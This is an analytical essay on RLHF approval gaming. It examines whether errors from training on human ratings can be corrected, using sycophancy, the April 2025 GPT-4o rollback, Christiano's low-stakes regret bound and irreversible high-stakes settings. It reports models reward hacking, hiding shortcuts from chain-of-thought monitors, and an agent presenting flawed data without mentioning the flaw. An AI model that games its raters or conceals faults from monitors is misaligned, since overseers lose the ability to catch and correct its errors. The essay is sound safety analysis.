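# High-stakes decisions in which one approval-gamed error is already catastrophic

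## Training on human approval, and the argument that its errors can be corrected

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it because many qualities they want in an answer, such as helpfulness or tact, are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a rule. Its well-known weakness is that people sometimes approve of answers that are worse than they look, and training on that approval makes such answers more common, even without any intent to deceive. A common reply is that this fault is manageable because the errors are small, users notice them, and developers train them away.

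The strength of that reply depends on what people use the system for. Bad advice about a business plan may cost somebody their savings, but an officer with minutes to decide whether a radar track is a missile could do far more harm by following bad advice, and later training would not undo it. The same worry applies to advice for leaders in a crisis, the response to a new epidemic and the control of power grids.

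### From ratings to behaviour

Developers begin with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They show people several answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as the basic recipe and notes that it is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code. Advice on contested judgements can't be checked this way, so training for it still relies heavily on people's preferences.

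The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links comparisons to scores. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then

P(a person prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher wins about 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true, so if raters tend to prefer a comforting falsehood to an unwelcome correction, the best-fitting scores rank the falsehood higher.

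In the last step, developers maximise the average score minus a penalty for straying from the starting model. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is its old probability times e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the optimisation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used this formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to show that training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with e^(βr) among the starting model's answers.

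Suppose a model goes along with a user's mistake in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the other 80%, and that going along always scores one point higher. With β = 2, training multiplies the odds of going along by e², or about 7.4, which raises the share of such answers from 20% to roughly 65%. If the starting model almost never went along with the mistake, the same multiplication would still leave the share small.

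Lambert describes how, with more optimization, the reward keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines. Lambert regards this as a problem that RLHF can never fully solve, because the reward is only a learned approximation of what people want.

### Approval gaming and deception

Approval gaming is behaviour that earns good ratings from human judges but is worse than it looks to them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes responses that "exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable". The best-known case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues measure it narrowly, as the rate at which a model endorses a false belief that the user has signalled, which excludes mistakes the model would make without that cue. Other kinds of gaming involve no agreement. For example, long,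 confident-sounding answers can score well without being more helpful.

In an older example from robotics, people watched a simulated robot hand and rated its attempts to grasp a ball. The network learned to hold the hand in front of the ball so that it looked to the observer like a grasp. The alignment researcher John Wentworth uses the case in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), an essay on how engineering by trial and error breaks down. Training produced many movements, people approved of some of them, and the algorithm made those more frequent. This is blind selection, meaning training that reinforces whatever people rated well, so that gaming can arise with no plan or intent in the model and without any representation of an observer to fool. Wentworth compares it to a software company whose executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The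 programs soon fail silently. No employee has to conceal anything on purpose, because the pay scheme favours whatever habits reduce the number of messages.

Deceptive alignment, in which a system understands its situation and feigns good behaviour to keep its influence for later, is a separate risk. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (Davis, 2024) is a dialogue between the optimist Simplicia and the pessimist Doomimir, in which Simplicia asks to set deception aside and consider only the risk of having trained the wrong thing. This helps the optimist's case because a deceptive system could choose when to act and resist correction. Blind selection gives a system no reason to do either, so if any errors can be corrected, the ones it produces should be.

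### The correctability objection

According to the objection, approval gaming happens but cannot end in catastrophe, meaning harm that nobody can repair and that is too great to accept even once. Its premises are as follows.

1. Each approval-gamed error is local. The harm falls on the conversation or task in which the error occurs, and it is limited.
2. Errors show up in use. People act on what the system tells them, some find out that it was wrong, and word reaches the developer.
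3. Developers can retrain or withdraw the system before the same error has recurred very often.
4. Retraining removes the fault or makes it rarer, and does not merely move it out of sight.
5. Therefore the harm from approval gaming stays bounded and never adds up to a catastrophe.

The argument requires only that developers correct errors faster than harm accumulates, even if they miss some errors and catch none before release.

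Davis's character Simplicia cites two results that support the argument that errors from training on human approval can be corrected. First, neural networks that learn to read handwritten digits still perform well with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided that no single wrong label appears as often as the right one. Simplicia asks why biased human ratings should then cause anything worse than "a small performance reduction". Second, a game-playing program that had learned to collect a coin at the right-hand edge of each level kept running right when the coin was elsewhere, but moving the coin around in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this.

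The digit result depends on mistakes cancelling out, as scattered ones do, but raters' mistakes often lean the same way. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models gave agreement a higher average score than correction on roughly 30 to 40% of test prompts in which a user pressed a wrong answer. On those prompts, more data of the same kind would only reinforce the error. The coin example is also limited, since the repair was easy for people who already knew what had gone wrong.

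### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Real deployment offers better evidence than the examples with digits and coins. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Lambert reproduces an exchange in which a user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful".

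OpenAI corrected the problem quickly, fully withdrawing the model about five days after its first release. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported widespread complaints, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

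The cause was close to a textbook case of blind selection. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how memory was handled, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, published on 29 April, said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

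Testing missed it for a related reason. The offline evaluations, which run a model against fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In the A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares results, people seemed to like it. None of the checks before release measured sycophancy specifically, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released it, which it later called "the wrong call". It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also concluded that evaluations will not catch everything and that "real-world use helps us spot problems", which amounts to a developer's own version of the correctability objection.

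The episode is strong evidence that a fault can be corrected quickly once it is seen, since a company with a product used by 500 million people a week reversed a bad change within days of seeing the problem. It is weaker evidence that faults will be noticed. This one was obvious enough for ordinary users to recognise and mock, yet it passed every check that depended on people liking the answers. A slighter bias, such as one toward whichever reading of an ambiguous report the user already favoured, might have drawn no complaints. Counting the known cases of gaming also cannot show how often gaming is noticed, because the count leaves out the failures that nobody noticed.

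### Whether the loop has already failed

Davis continued the dialogue in the comments, where Simplicia discusses sycophancy. She expects some of it and considers it a problem, but calls "mere" sycophancy "a significantly less terrifying failure mode" than a model that spontaneously threatens or bribes its raters. A language model gets most of its abilities from predicting ordinary text, and the later training on ratings only adjusts it, with a penalty for straying far from where it started. Becoming more agreeable is a much smaller change than starting a campaign of bribery. Simplicia is also hopeful because researchers can study these systems now, before their successors are powerful enough to kill anyone, and the "iterative design loop hasn't failed yet". She admits that this cannot last forever.

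Engineers ordinarily try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it, and try again. Wentworth argues that RLHF makes it harder to see what goes wrong. A system can appear free of problems because it has none or because raters can't see the ones it has, and training on ratings rewards both. This training does remove some faults, but those that remain are disproportionately the ones people overlook.

Wentworth also replied to Simplicia in the comments, taking over Doomimir's part. He argued that design loops usually fail because nobody notices the problem, so not having noticed a failure is poor evidence that the loop works. In his everyday examples, raters who share a false belief reward a model for repeating it, and raters with no time to check citations reward citations that look thorough. Raters who score an answer on the spot cannot reward attention to harms that appear years later, as those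 of leaded petrol did. Tricking raters also works better than bribing them, because a chatbot's promise of payment is worth little to them.

Simplicia had cited a 2020 experiment in which Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise text. People's preference for the summaries first rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point, which seemed to show over-optimisation. Wentworth replied that the experimenters had also used human ratings to evaluate the summaries, so they could not detect cases in which the ratings themselves were wrong. A real test needs a better judge than the one who supplied the training labels. Researchers can arrange this by training a model on labels from a deliberately weak judge and checking it against a stronger one.

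In the comments on Wentworth's essay, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to treating iteration as something that either works or fails. Ngo wrote that techniques like RLHF partly fix problems and partly hide them. In Ngo's view, iteration can work more or less well, and humanity has to reach some threshold on that scale to survive. RLHF helps up to a point, and Ngo tends to think it can help enough to reach the threshold, provided that people do not overuse it. Wentworth answered that companies will train away visible faults anyway because customers complain about them, so further research on RLHF matters only in a narrow range of cases. He put the probability that iteration fails to align artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) "close to 1". Ngo thought the argument fell far short of justifying such confidence.

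Ngo seems right on that last point. The examples of dashboards and leaded petrol show that a loop can fail unseen, but not how often. Harms reaches a similar position from a gloomier starting point in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, guessing that very careful developers would have about an 11% chance of iterating their way to an AI that fully accepts correction, which is unlikely but not knowably zero. Wentworth replied that training can select for outputs that sound like honest self-examination, but not for the self-examination itself. That doesn't settle how often failures stay hidden, but it does cast doubt on the premise that errors show up in use, since the people who would have to notice them are often the people whose approval produced them.

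### Correcting the system and undoing the harm

Even if developers always find and fix the fault, the fix comes too late for users who have already received a bad reply. Restoring the earlier GPT-4o changed only the replies that users received afterwards. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, relays a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and received them. A user who really had an eating disorder would have received such a reply before the model was withdrawn.

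One commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that iteration presumably reaches a solution eventually, if there is one, but nothing guarantees that it does so within N attempts, where N is the number the world allows before an irreversible catastrophe. Wentworth agreed that irreversible catastrophe described the danger better than the sudden jump in AI abilities that the essay had listed. Wentworth also observed in the comments that acting just once on malicious advice from an AI could permanently break the design loop. Unintentionally wrong advice can have the same result if it reads well enough for somebody to act on it.

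Retraining changes only a system's future outputs. People have to repair the harm from earlier outputs by other means, such as a refund, a second medical opinion or a corrected report. These are so readily available in everyday use that it is easy to credit retraining with the whole recovery. That mistake does little damage in settings the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls "low-stakes", where a small number of decisions can't matter much. Where nobody can repair the harm, even retraining within the hour protects only against future errors, so the argument that errors can be corrected depends entirely on its claim that a single error does limited harm.

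## The limit on the cost of one error that the argument needs

In 2021 Christiano made precise the idea that a single error does limited harm. He defined a low-stakes setting as one where all that matters is an AI system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain.

Christiano wanted to split the problem of making AI systems do what people want into two tasks. Developers have to find an objective worth training on, and they have to make sure that the system never does something disastrous in a situation they didn't foresee. In a low-stakes setting they can put the second task aside, because the system can learn from handling an unfamiliar situation badly, and the mistake does very little harm.

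### Christiano's definition

A system receives inputs x[1], x[2], … x[T] and produces outputs y[1], y[2], … y[T], so T is the total number of decisions. The rest of the definition uses these quantities:

- U[t](y) is the expected utility (the average value of how things turn out) if the system outputs y at decision t and then behaves well at every later decision.
- ρ, the Greek letter rho, is a limit on the difference between U[t](y) and U[t](y′) for any decision and any two outputs. It is the most that one output can cost if the system makes every later decision well.
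- k, the latency, is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results of earlier ones. They can train it on everything up to decision t before it has to make decision t + k.

The target is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that behaved well throughout, to O(ρk√T), meaning at most some fixed multiple of ρk√T. Learning theorists call this loss regret.

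The limit grows with the square root of the number of decisions, T, because the system learns. A system that never improved could lose ρ on every decision, or ρT in total, so doubling the number of decisions would double the loss. Under the target, doubling the number of decisions raises the limit by only about 41%, and the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. A system can meet this target only if developers keep retraining it on its own results.

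Christiano's derivation takes the case k = 1. Write y*[t] for the output that a well-behaved system would give at decision t. Since U[t] already assumes good behaviour afterwards, the value of the situation after the actual output equals the value of giving the right output next: U[t](y[t]) = U[t+1](y*[t+1]). Add up the shortfalls over all the decisions, and the terms in the middle cancel:

Σ (U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t])) = U[1](y*[1]) − U[T](y[T])

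The right-hand side is the value of behaving well throughout minus the value actually obtained. This total loss is therefore a sum of losses on single decisions, each at most ρ, and training that reduces those losses reduces the total.

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a model slightly after each batch of results. It has a provable √T guarantee when the loss function is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, with no separate low points where training could get stuck. Neural networks don't meet that condition. Christiano admits this and instead argues heuristically that if training fails to find the best model, the failure should limit well-behaved and badly behaved models alike, so the guarantee should still roughly hold relative to the best model that training can reach.

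The derivation also assumes a training signal that is right about U on average, which is a more important gap for training on approval. Christiano concedes that nobody can compute U, since the best choice may depend on facts that come to light only years later. A rater's approval is used in place of U, and approval gaming consists of the cases where that approval is wrong.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, allow for errors that remain after training. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use, and theirs concerns an AI research agent trained through debates between AI systems. They extend the limit to O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the share of decisions the system may still get wrong after training has converged. Retraining does not reduce the added term, which grows with every decision. Approval-gamed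 errors fall under this term whenever the people supplying the new ratings have the same blind spot as those who supplied the old ones.

### The bound in numbers

Suppose a system makes a million decisions and has a latency of 1,000. The square root of a million is 1,000, so if we ignore the added term for now and set the hidden constant to 1, the bound is 1,000 × 1,000 × ρ, or a million times ρ.

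If ρ is a billionth of everything at stake, the system can lose at most a thousandth of the total. If ρ is a millionth, the bound equals the total and so rules nothing out. If ρ is everything at stake, the bound is a million times the total. Faster retraining doesn't make the bound useful in this last case. With k = 1, meaning an update after every decision, it is still a thousand times the total, and even for a system that makes only one decision it equals the total.

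In this example, retraining adds nothing to the guarantee, even when ρ is small. A million decisions that each lose at most ρ can't lose more than a million times ρ in total anyway. The bound improves on that simple count only when T is larger than k². Until then, the reassurance comes entirely from the assumption that one error does little harm. At 100 million decisions, the bound is ten million times ρ, a tenth of the largest possible loss.

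The result also depends on whose losses make up "everything at stake". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) separates endurable harms, which victims can recover from or cope with, from terminal ones, which destroy or permanently cripple them. Either kind can affect one person, a people or all of humanity. Bostrom's example is a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, which would not end humanity's prospects but might be terminal for the cities hit. If the total is the whole future of humanity, the loss of a city may be a small fraction of it, and the decision that caused the loss may count as low-stakes. To rule out a catastrophe for that city, the total has to be limited to what the people who would bear the harm have to lose.

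### What ρ leaves in

The definition of U favours the optimist by assuming that the system learns perfectly and makes only one bad decision. ρ measures the harm that remains. If an assistant books the wrong flight, good behaviour afterwards includes noticing the mistake, rebooking and asking for a refund, so the remaining harm is a fee and perhaps a lost afternoon. If an assistant persuades a demolition crew that an occupied building is empty, flawless advice afterwards would not undo the harm to the people inside.

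In the correctability objection, the claim that errors are local means that ρ is small. The claim that developers retrain in time concerns k, and the claim that retraining removes the fault concerns ε′. Users also have to notice errors, because otherwise the new training data won't record the losses. Only the claim about ρ limits the harm from an error that has already happened, so ρ is the limit that the objection assumes.

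Christiano stressed in discussion that low stakes is an assumption about the problem people face in the world, not a property of the AI system. A model that tends slightly to agree with its user has a tiny ρ when it helps write wedding speeches and a much larger ρ in a control room.

The limit also has to hold at every moment, even the worst. Suppose a disaster happens only if a hundred separate precautions all fail. Losing the first does almost no harm if the system behaves well afterwards, because it would then never remove the rest. But once ninety-nine are gone, losing the last causes the disaster. A setting with many safeguards can therefore have a high ρ if they can lapse one at a time without anybody noticing.

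Buhl and colleagues define Z as the smallest number of individually bad actions that could bring about an unacceptable outcome. Because they can't tell where the training signal fails, they treat every error that training leaves behind as though an adversary had chosen it. That is probably too pessimistic for blind selection when Z is large, since undirected errors have no tendency to fall on the particular decisions a disaster requires. If a system errs on 1% of decisions, independently each time, the probability that ten particular decisions all go wrong is one in 10²⁰. Errors that come from a shared habit aren't independent, so the true figure would be higher, but it could still be very small. With Z = 1, a single critical decision goes wrong one time in a hundred. The absence of intent therefore lowers the risk much more when a disaster takes many coordinated steps than when it takes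 one.

### The same error in many copies

ρ is defined on the assumption that the next decision will be a good one, but until somebody retrains a model, it repeats its error whenever the same situation comes up. The bound therefore multiplies ρ by k. Christiano describes the product ρk as the total damage that AI systems can do before retraining.

Latency is measured in decisions, so a short time can still mean a large k. If a developer retrains every week, k is 7 for a model that makes one decision a day, but may be in the billions for a model that answers questions around the world. OpenAI took three days to begin withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o. Suppose that a tenth of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users each received one bad reply in that time. Then k is 50 million, and if each error costs a dollar, the total is $50 million.

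Copies of one model have the same parameters, so they tend to err in the same direction, whereas fifty million human advisers would make different mistakes, some of which would cancel out. Shared errors can do more harm together than they would separately. If an assistant wrongly tells one saver that a sound bank is about to fail, the saver withdraws money needlessly and the bank is unharmed, but if it tells a hundred thousand savers on the same morning, the bank may actually fail. Each piece of advice seemed low-stakes on the assumption that the next would be better, but the advice couldn't improve until the model was retrained.

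For this reason, Buhl and colleagues require evidence that developers update the model often enough and have an effective way of updating all its copies. These conditions are hard to meet when customers run the model on their own computers, because the developer may not be able to change those copies at all.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem of large, irreversible errors with an example called "Heaven or Hell". A learning agent has two actions and no prior knowledge. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Trying either one reveals which is which, but the agent can't go back and choose again. No algorithm can guarantee a high reward here, because the agent can only learn which action is right by taking one.

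Christiano's bound gives the right result in this example. Suppose each step in Heaven gives a reward of 1, each step in Hell gives 0, and there are T steps. After the wrong choice, even an agent that behaves perfectly gets no reward, so ρ equals T, the total reward at stake. With k = 1, the bound is T√T, which is more than the agent could lose.

According to Plaut and colleagues, nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from any error. Some theorists return the agent to its starting point at regular intervals, and others assume that it can always get from any state to any other. The assumption is less obvious when theorists compare the agent only with what a good policy would do from the agent's current state. By that measure, an agent in Hell, where every action is equally bad, scores perfectly. A developer who judges an advisory system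 only by its advice since the last update makes much the same comparison, and the result can be excellent while earlier harm remains.

The usual target in the theory, an average loss per decision that falls towards zero, has a similar weakness. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that this target is compatible with arbitrarily costly mistakes. One fatal error among a million decisions adds only a millionth of its cost to the average. They therefore multiply together the chances of getting through each decision without a catastrophe, which gives the chance of surviving them all. A 99.9999% chance at each of a million decisions gives an overall chance of about 37%. Both papers also show that an agent can do better if it may ask a mentor, a supervisor who tells it what to do before it acts.

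Christiano's definition itself relies on a little trial and error. It assumes that the system sometimes acts at random, so that U[t](y) is defined for outputs the system would not normally choose. Random actions do little harm when the stakes of every output are low, but Plaut and colleagues observe that nobody wants autonomous weapons or surgical robots to learn by trying every possible behaviour.

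Bostrom made the corresponding point about societies. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and industrial accidents because these happened many times and left survivors who could learn from them. They cannot rely on seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it when a disaster leaves no opportunity to learn.

### Whether the assumption is hidden

Christiano openly assumes that no single error does much harm. He puts the assumption in the name of the setting and in the formula, and presents it as a simplification that makes part of a larger problem easier to study. His earlier essay *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) deals with the remaining part. It defines a catastrophe as an event that people won't allow "even a single time". He judges a learning algorithm by two separate numbers, the probability of catastrophic failure and the reward if no such failure occurs, so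 a good average can't make up for a disaster. He also warns that a powerful system's catastrophic actions might "look inoffensive to a human judge". Human approval would then be least reliable where errors do the most harm.

Buhl and colleagues require the developer to demonstrate that the stakes are low. Their agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a research paper, after which staff reset the data centre. The developer must show that the agent could not take Z bad actions in a single run. They acknowledge that the argument fails in high-stakes contexts, and that the low-stakes condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

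Developers' informal statements are less clear. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and it therefore adopts gradual public release as a principle. It sets no limit on how much harm one error may do, though it lists "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible harms and suggests restricting a model to trusted users or constrained environments if its risks become unacceptable. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closer to stating the condition in an interview on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the GPT-4o update. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI* (2025), Altman said that developers learn to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". The interviewer, Chris Anderson,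 had objected that a good track record isn't the issue when the technology's power is growing exponentially. Altman agreed that the stakes would rise.

So the accusation is fair against the shortest versions of the argument, such as OpenAI's remark after the GPT-4o episode that real-world use helps to spot problems, which includes no condition. Altman does state a condition, and so does Davis's character Simplicia, who takes comfort that today's systems aren't yet powerful enough to kill anyone. But both tie the condition to how advanced AI has become, whereas ρ depends on what people do with an output. A model far too weak to seize control of anything can still mislead someone who controls something dangerous. The stakes may be "relatively low" in nearly all of a chatbot's conversations and still be very high in one of them.

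### Slow harm in a low-stakes setting

In Christiano's view, low stakes alone don't make a system safe. If a world had so many safeguards that any big change had to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days, no single decision would matter much, and developers would have plenty of time to retrain. But he warns that AI could still cause enormous trouble there if people can't understand what it is doing, because the situation could deteriorate in a thousand small steps.

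The term that Buhl and colleagues added to the bound gives a rough idea of the size of this danger. If ρ is again a billionth of everything at stake, and 1% of decisions stay wrong however often developers retrain, then ρε′T equals the entire total after a hundred billion decisions. This is an upper limit, which the loss would reach only if every error caused the maximum loss and none offset another. But errors that lean one way do accumulate, such as those caused by the preference for agreement that Shapira and colleagues found in public reward models.

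A small ρ therefore protects the correctability argument against the single fatal error, but not against slow harm that raters keep approving.

### Three questions for a real setting

Nobody can look up ρ for a hospital or a ministry, but people can learn a good deal about it by asking how an error would unfold there. *Collingridge and Educational Technology* (Croy, 1996) discusses an older version of this idea, David Collingridge's proposal that people who must choose a technology without knowing its effects should prefer choices they can correct later. Croy objects that keeping a decision correctable is expensive, and says the expense depends on the cost of monitoring, the cost of an error, and the time needed to correct it. For a system that gives advice, similar considerations lead to three questions.

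Errors differ in how long people have to stop the harm after somebody acts on the output. A bank may be able to recall a mistaken payment for hours or days, but when a surgeon removes the wrong kidney, the harm is final immediately.

Noticing an error helps in the case at hand only if someone who can still intervene learns of it before the harm is final. A report to the developer may prevent later errors, but someone on the spot has to stop the current one. That person is most likely the user, who has just approved the advice, so much depends on whether anyone else checks the advice and what evidence they check it against.

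People can recover deleted files from a backup and return money to its owner. Compensation for an injury can be generous without restoring anything, and a court's ability to put a figure on the injury doesn't make ρ small. Suppose a model prescribes ten times the right dose. If the pharmacist queries the prescription, the patient loses a few minutes. If a pathologist is the first to find the error, the patient is already dead, though the developer may still correct the model that evening.

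## How training on approval produces errors that the approver does not catch

A user who has just approved a piece of advice is in a poor position to notice its errors. Training on approval makes this worse by fitting the advice to raters whose judgment is similar to the user's.

### From a rating to a signature

Suppose an airline uses a language model to help decide when aircraft can return to service after maintenance. The model reads the inspection records and drafts a recommendation, which an engineer either signs or sends back.

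Months earlier, the developer paid people to compare pairs of draft recommendations. One rater compared two drafts about the same wing. The first described the records as incomplete and recommended another inspection. The second went through the inspections one by one, gave a reason why each result was within limits, and recommended release, but it treated a missing crack measurement as a normal one. The rater would have had to read sixty pages of records to find this error, with only a few minutes for each pair, and would never learn whether the wing was cracked. The rater chose the second draft because it looked more thorough.

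On other pairs, the same rater correctly rejected drafts that contradicted themselves or named the wrong aircraft, and training made such faults rarer. But the reward model learned from all these choices together. It learned to give low scores to contradictions and high scores to lists of inspections that looked complete, and the optimisation then applied those scores to thousands of cases that no rater had read.

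Now the engineer receives a draft that treats another missing measurement as normal. The engineer knows far more about wings than the rater did, but has a dozen other aircraft waiting. Like the rater, the engineer sees a tidy list and can't yet know whether the wing is cracked. An engineer who judges the draft by the cues that persuaded the rater will sign it.

The work appears to have been checked by two people, a rater during training and the airline's engineer afterwards. If each misses 20% of flaws, 4 flaws in 100 get past both when their misses are independent, and 20 in 100 do when they miss the same ones. Training pushes the result towards 20, because it removes the flaws that raters can see and leaves the engineer with the rest. The engineer's record may also mislead the airline, since an engineer who caught 80% of the errors in colleagues' drafts may catch far fewer once training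 has removed the usual signs of a bad draft.

Wentworth points out in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that the same selection happens even when the network is weak.

### A thousand recommendations

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are flawed, and a reviewer catches 80 of the flawed ones. The developer then trains the model on the reviewer's rejections until the reviewer finds nothing to reject. In 40 of the 80 cases, the model now gets the substance right, but in the other 40 the flaw remains and the text no longer shows it. The number of flawed recommendations that get through rises from 20 to 60.

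The model now makes 60 flawed recommendations instead of 100, so someone who would have followed them all without checking is better off. An organisation that relied on the reviewer is worse off, because about 2% of the recommendations it approved used to be flawed (20 of 920), and now 6% are (60 of 1,000). The rejection rate, the figure a developer can most easily watch, has fallen from 8% to zero.

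The result depends on h, the share of visible flaws that training hides instead of fixing. The number of flawed recommendations that get through is 20 + 80h, which is 60 when h is a half. If h is only 5%, the number is 24, barely more than the 20 before training. Since 76 recommendations that the reviewer used to reject are also now sound, most people would call the training a success.

Even if h is zero, 20 flaws still get through, because the reviewer's rejections contain no information about flaws the reviewer missed. Training can reduce those only as a side effect, for instance if practice at reading records carefully prevents flaws of every kind. If it removes a share g of them, 20(1 − g) + 80h flaws get through, which is fewer than 20 only when h is less than a quarter of g. For example, training that removes half of the unseen flaws is an improvement only if it hides fewer than one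 in eight of the visible ones.

The formula for the ideal result of training, which multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(βr), gives a rough idea of what determines h. Suppose that for some kind of record the starting model gives a visibly flawed answer 80% of the time, a sound answer 10% of the time, and a flawed answer that looks sound the remaining 10%. Raters can't tell the last two apart, so they give both the same score, say two points more than the visibly flawed answer. With β = 2, training multiplies the odds of each against the visibly flawed answer by e⁴, or about 55. Visibly flawed answers fall to about 7%, and the other two rise to about 47% each. The ratio between sound answers and flawed ones that look sound does not change, because both get the same score.

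If the task is harder, and the starting model gives a sound answer 2% of the time and a flawed answer that looks sound 18% of the time, then nine-tenths of the answers that replace visibly flawed ones will also be flawed. The share will be even higher if raters slightly prefer the flawed answers, perhaps because they are more confident. A one-point advantage turns an even split into about 88 to 12 in favor of the flawed answers. So h should be highest where good answers are rare and hard to tell from bad ones.

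Real training never quite reaches this ideal result. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during a training run. Such measurements may eventually replace illustrative numbers like these.

### The question that nobody asked

The engineer could have found the missing measurement by reading the records, but there are some flaws an approver would not think to check for. Wentworth imagines somebody asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that can be built in a garage. The design works as advertised, the builder shares the plans online, and soon people everywhere have cheap, clean power. Nobody thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, although the model would have answered that it could. Before long people work this out, and anyone can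 make a thermonuclear weapon at home.

A rater would have given this answer top marks because it is accurate, does what the request asked, and passes every test of whether the generator produces power. Building more generators would not reveal that they could be turned into bombs, because they would still work properly. Even if someone noticed the danger later, they could not take back the plans.

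Wentworth argues that training models to raise the questions people forget fails when the rater can't judge the answers. He gives the example of a medieval lord watching a technologist make gunpowder. One adviser could warn the lord that the powder will explode, but a rival could claim that the procedure lets people see distant enemies, and the lord doesn't know enough to tell who is right. He could test the recipe, but he would then be mixing explosives on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust. If the lord were the rater, training would favour whichever claim sounded plausible to someone who had never heard of explosives.

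Both stories are invented and extreme. Raters do reward models for mentioning dangers that the raters recognise, so a model trained today might well volunteer the obvious warning about a fusion device. The stories apply to dangers that raters don't recognise. Smaller failures of the same kind do occur, however. In the 2026 Redwood Research essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes having AI agents build a set of questions that should take several steps of reasoning to answer. In the first version, the questions themselves gave away an intermediate answer. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the agent showed a neatly formatted sample without mentioning any problem, but it identified the fault immediately when asked whether there were any issues.

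### Measuring what training hides

Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that both people and reward models sometimes rate a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained models on approval and then gave people three to ten minutes to judge the answers. Training made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems.

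Google has since published figures that come close to measuring h. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning during training, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

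If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. Somebody monitoring the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. The penalty was automated rather than applied by a human rater, and traces of the shortcut remained in the solution even when the model's account of it disappeared. But someone who relies on that account to decide whether to approve the work could still miss the shortcut.

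Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses accidents at Anthropic similar to Google's (CoT, or chain of thought, is the written reasoning). One risk it describes is that misleading reasoning could cause researchers to wrongly attribute bad behaviour they observe to a mistake. According to the essay, however, Anthropic did not rely much on such reasoning for the claims in its risk report.

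### Models that work towards the grader

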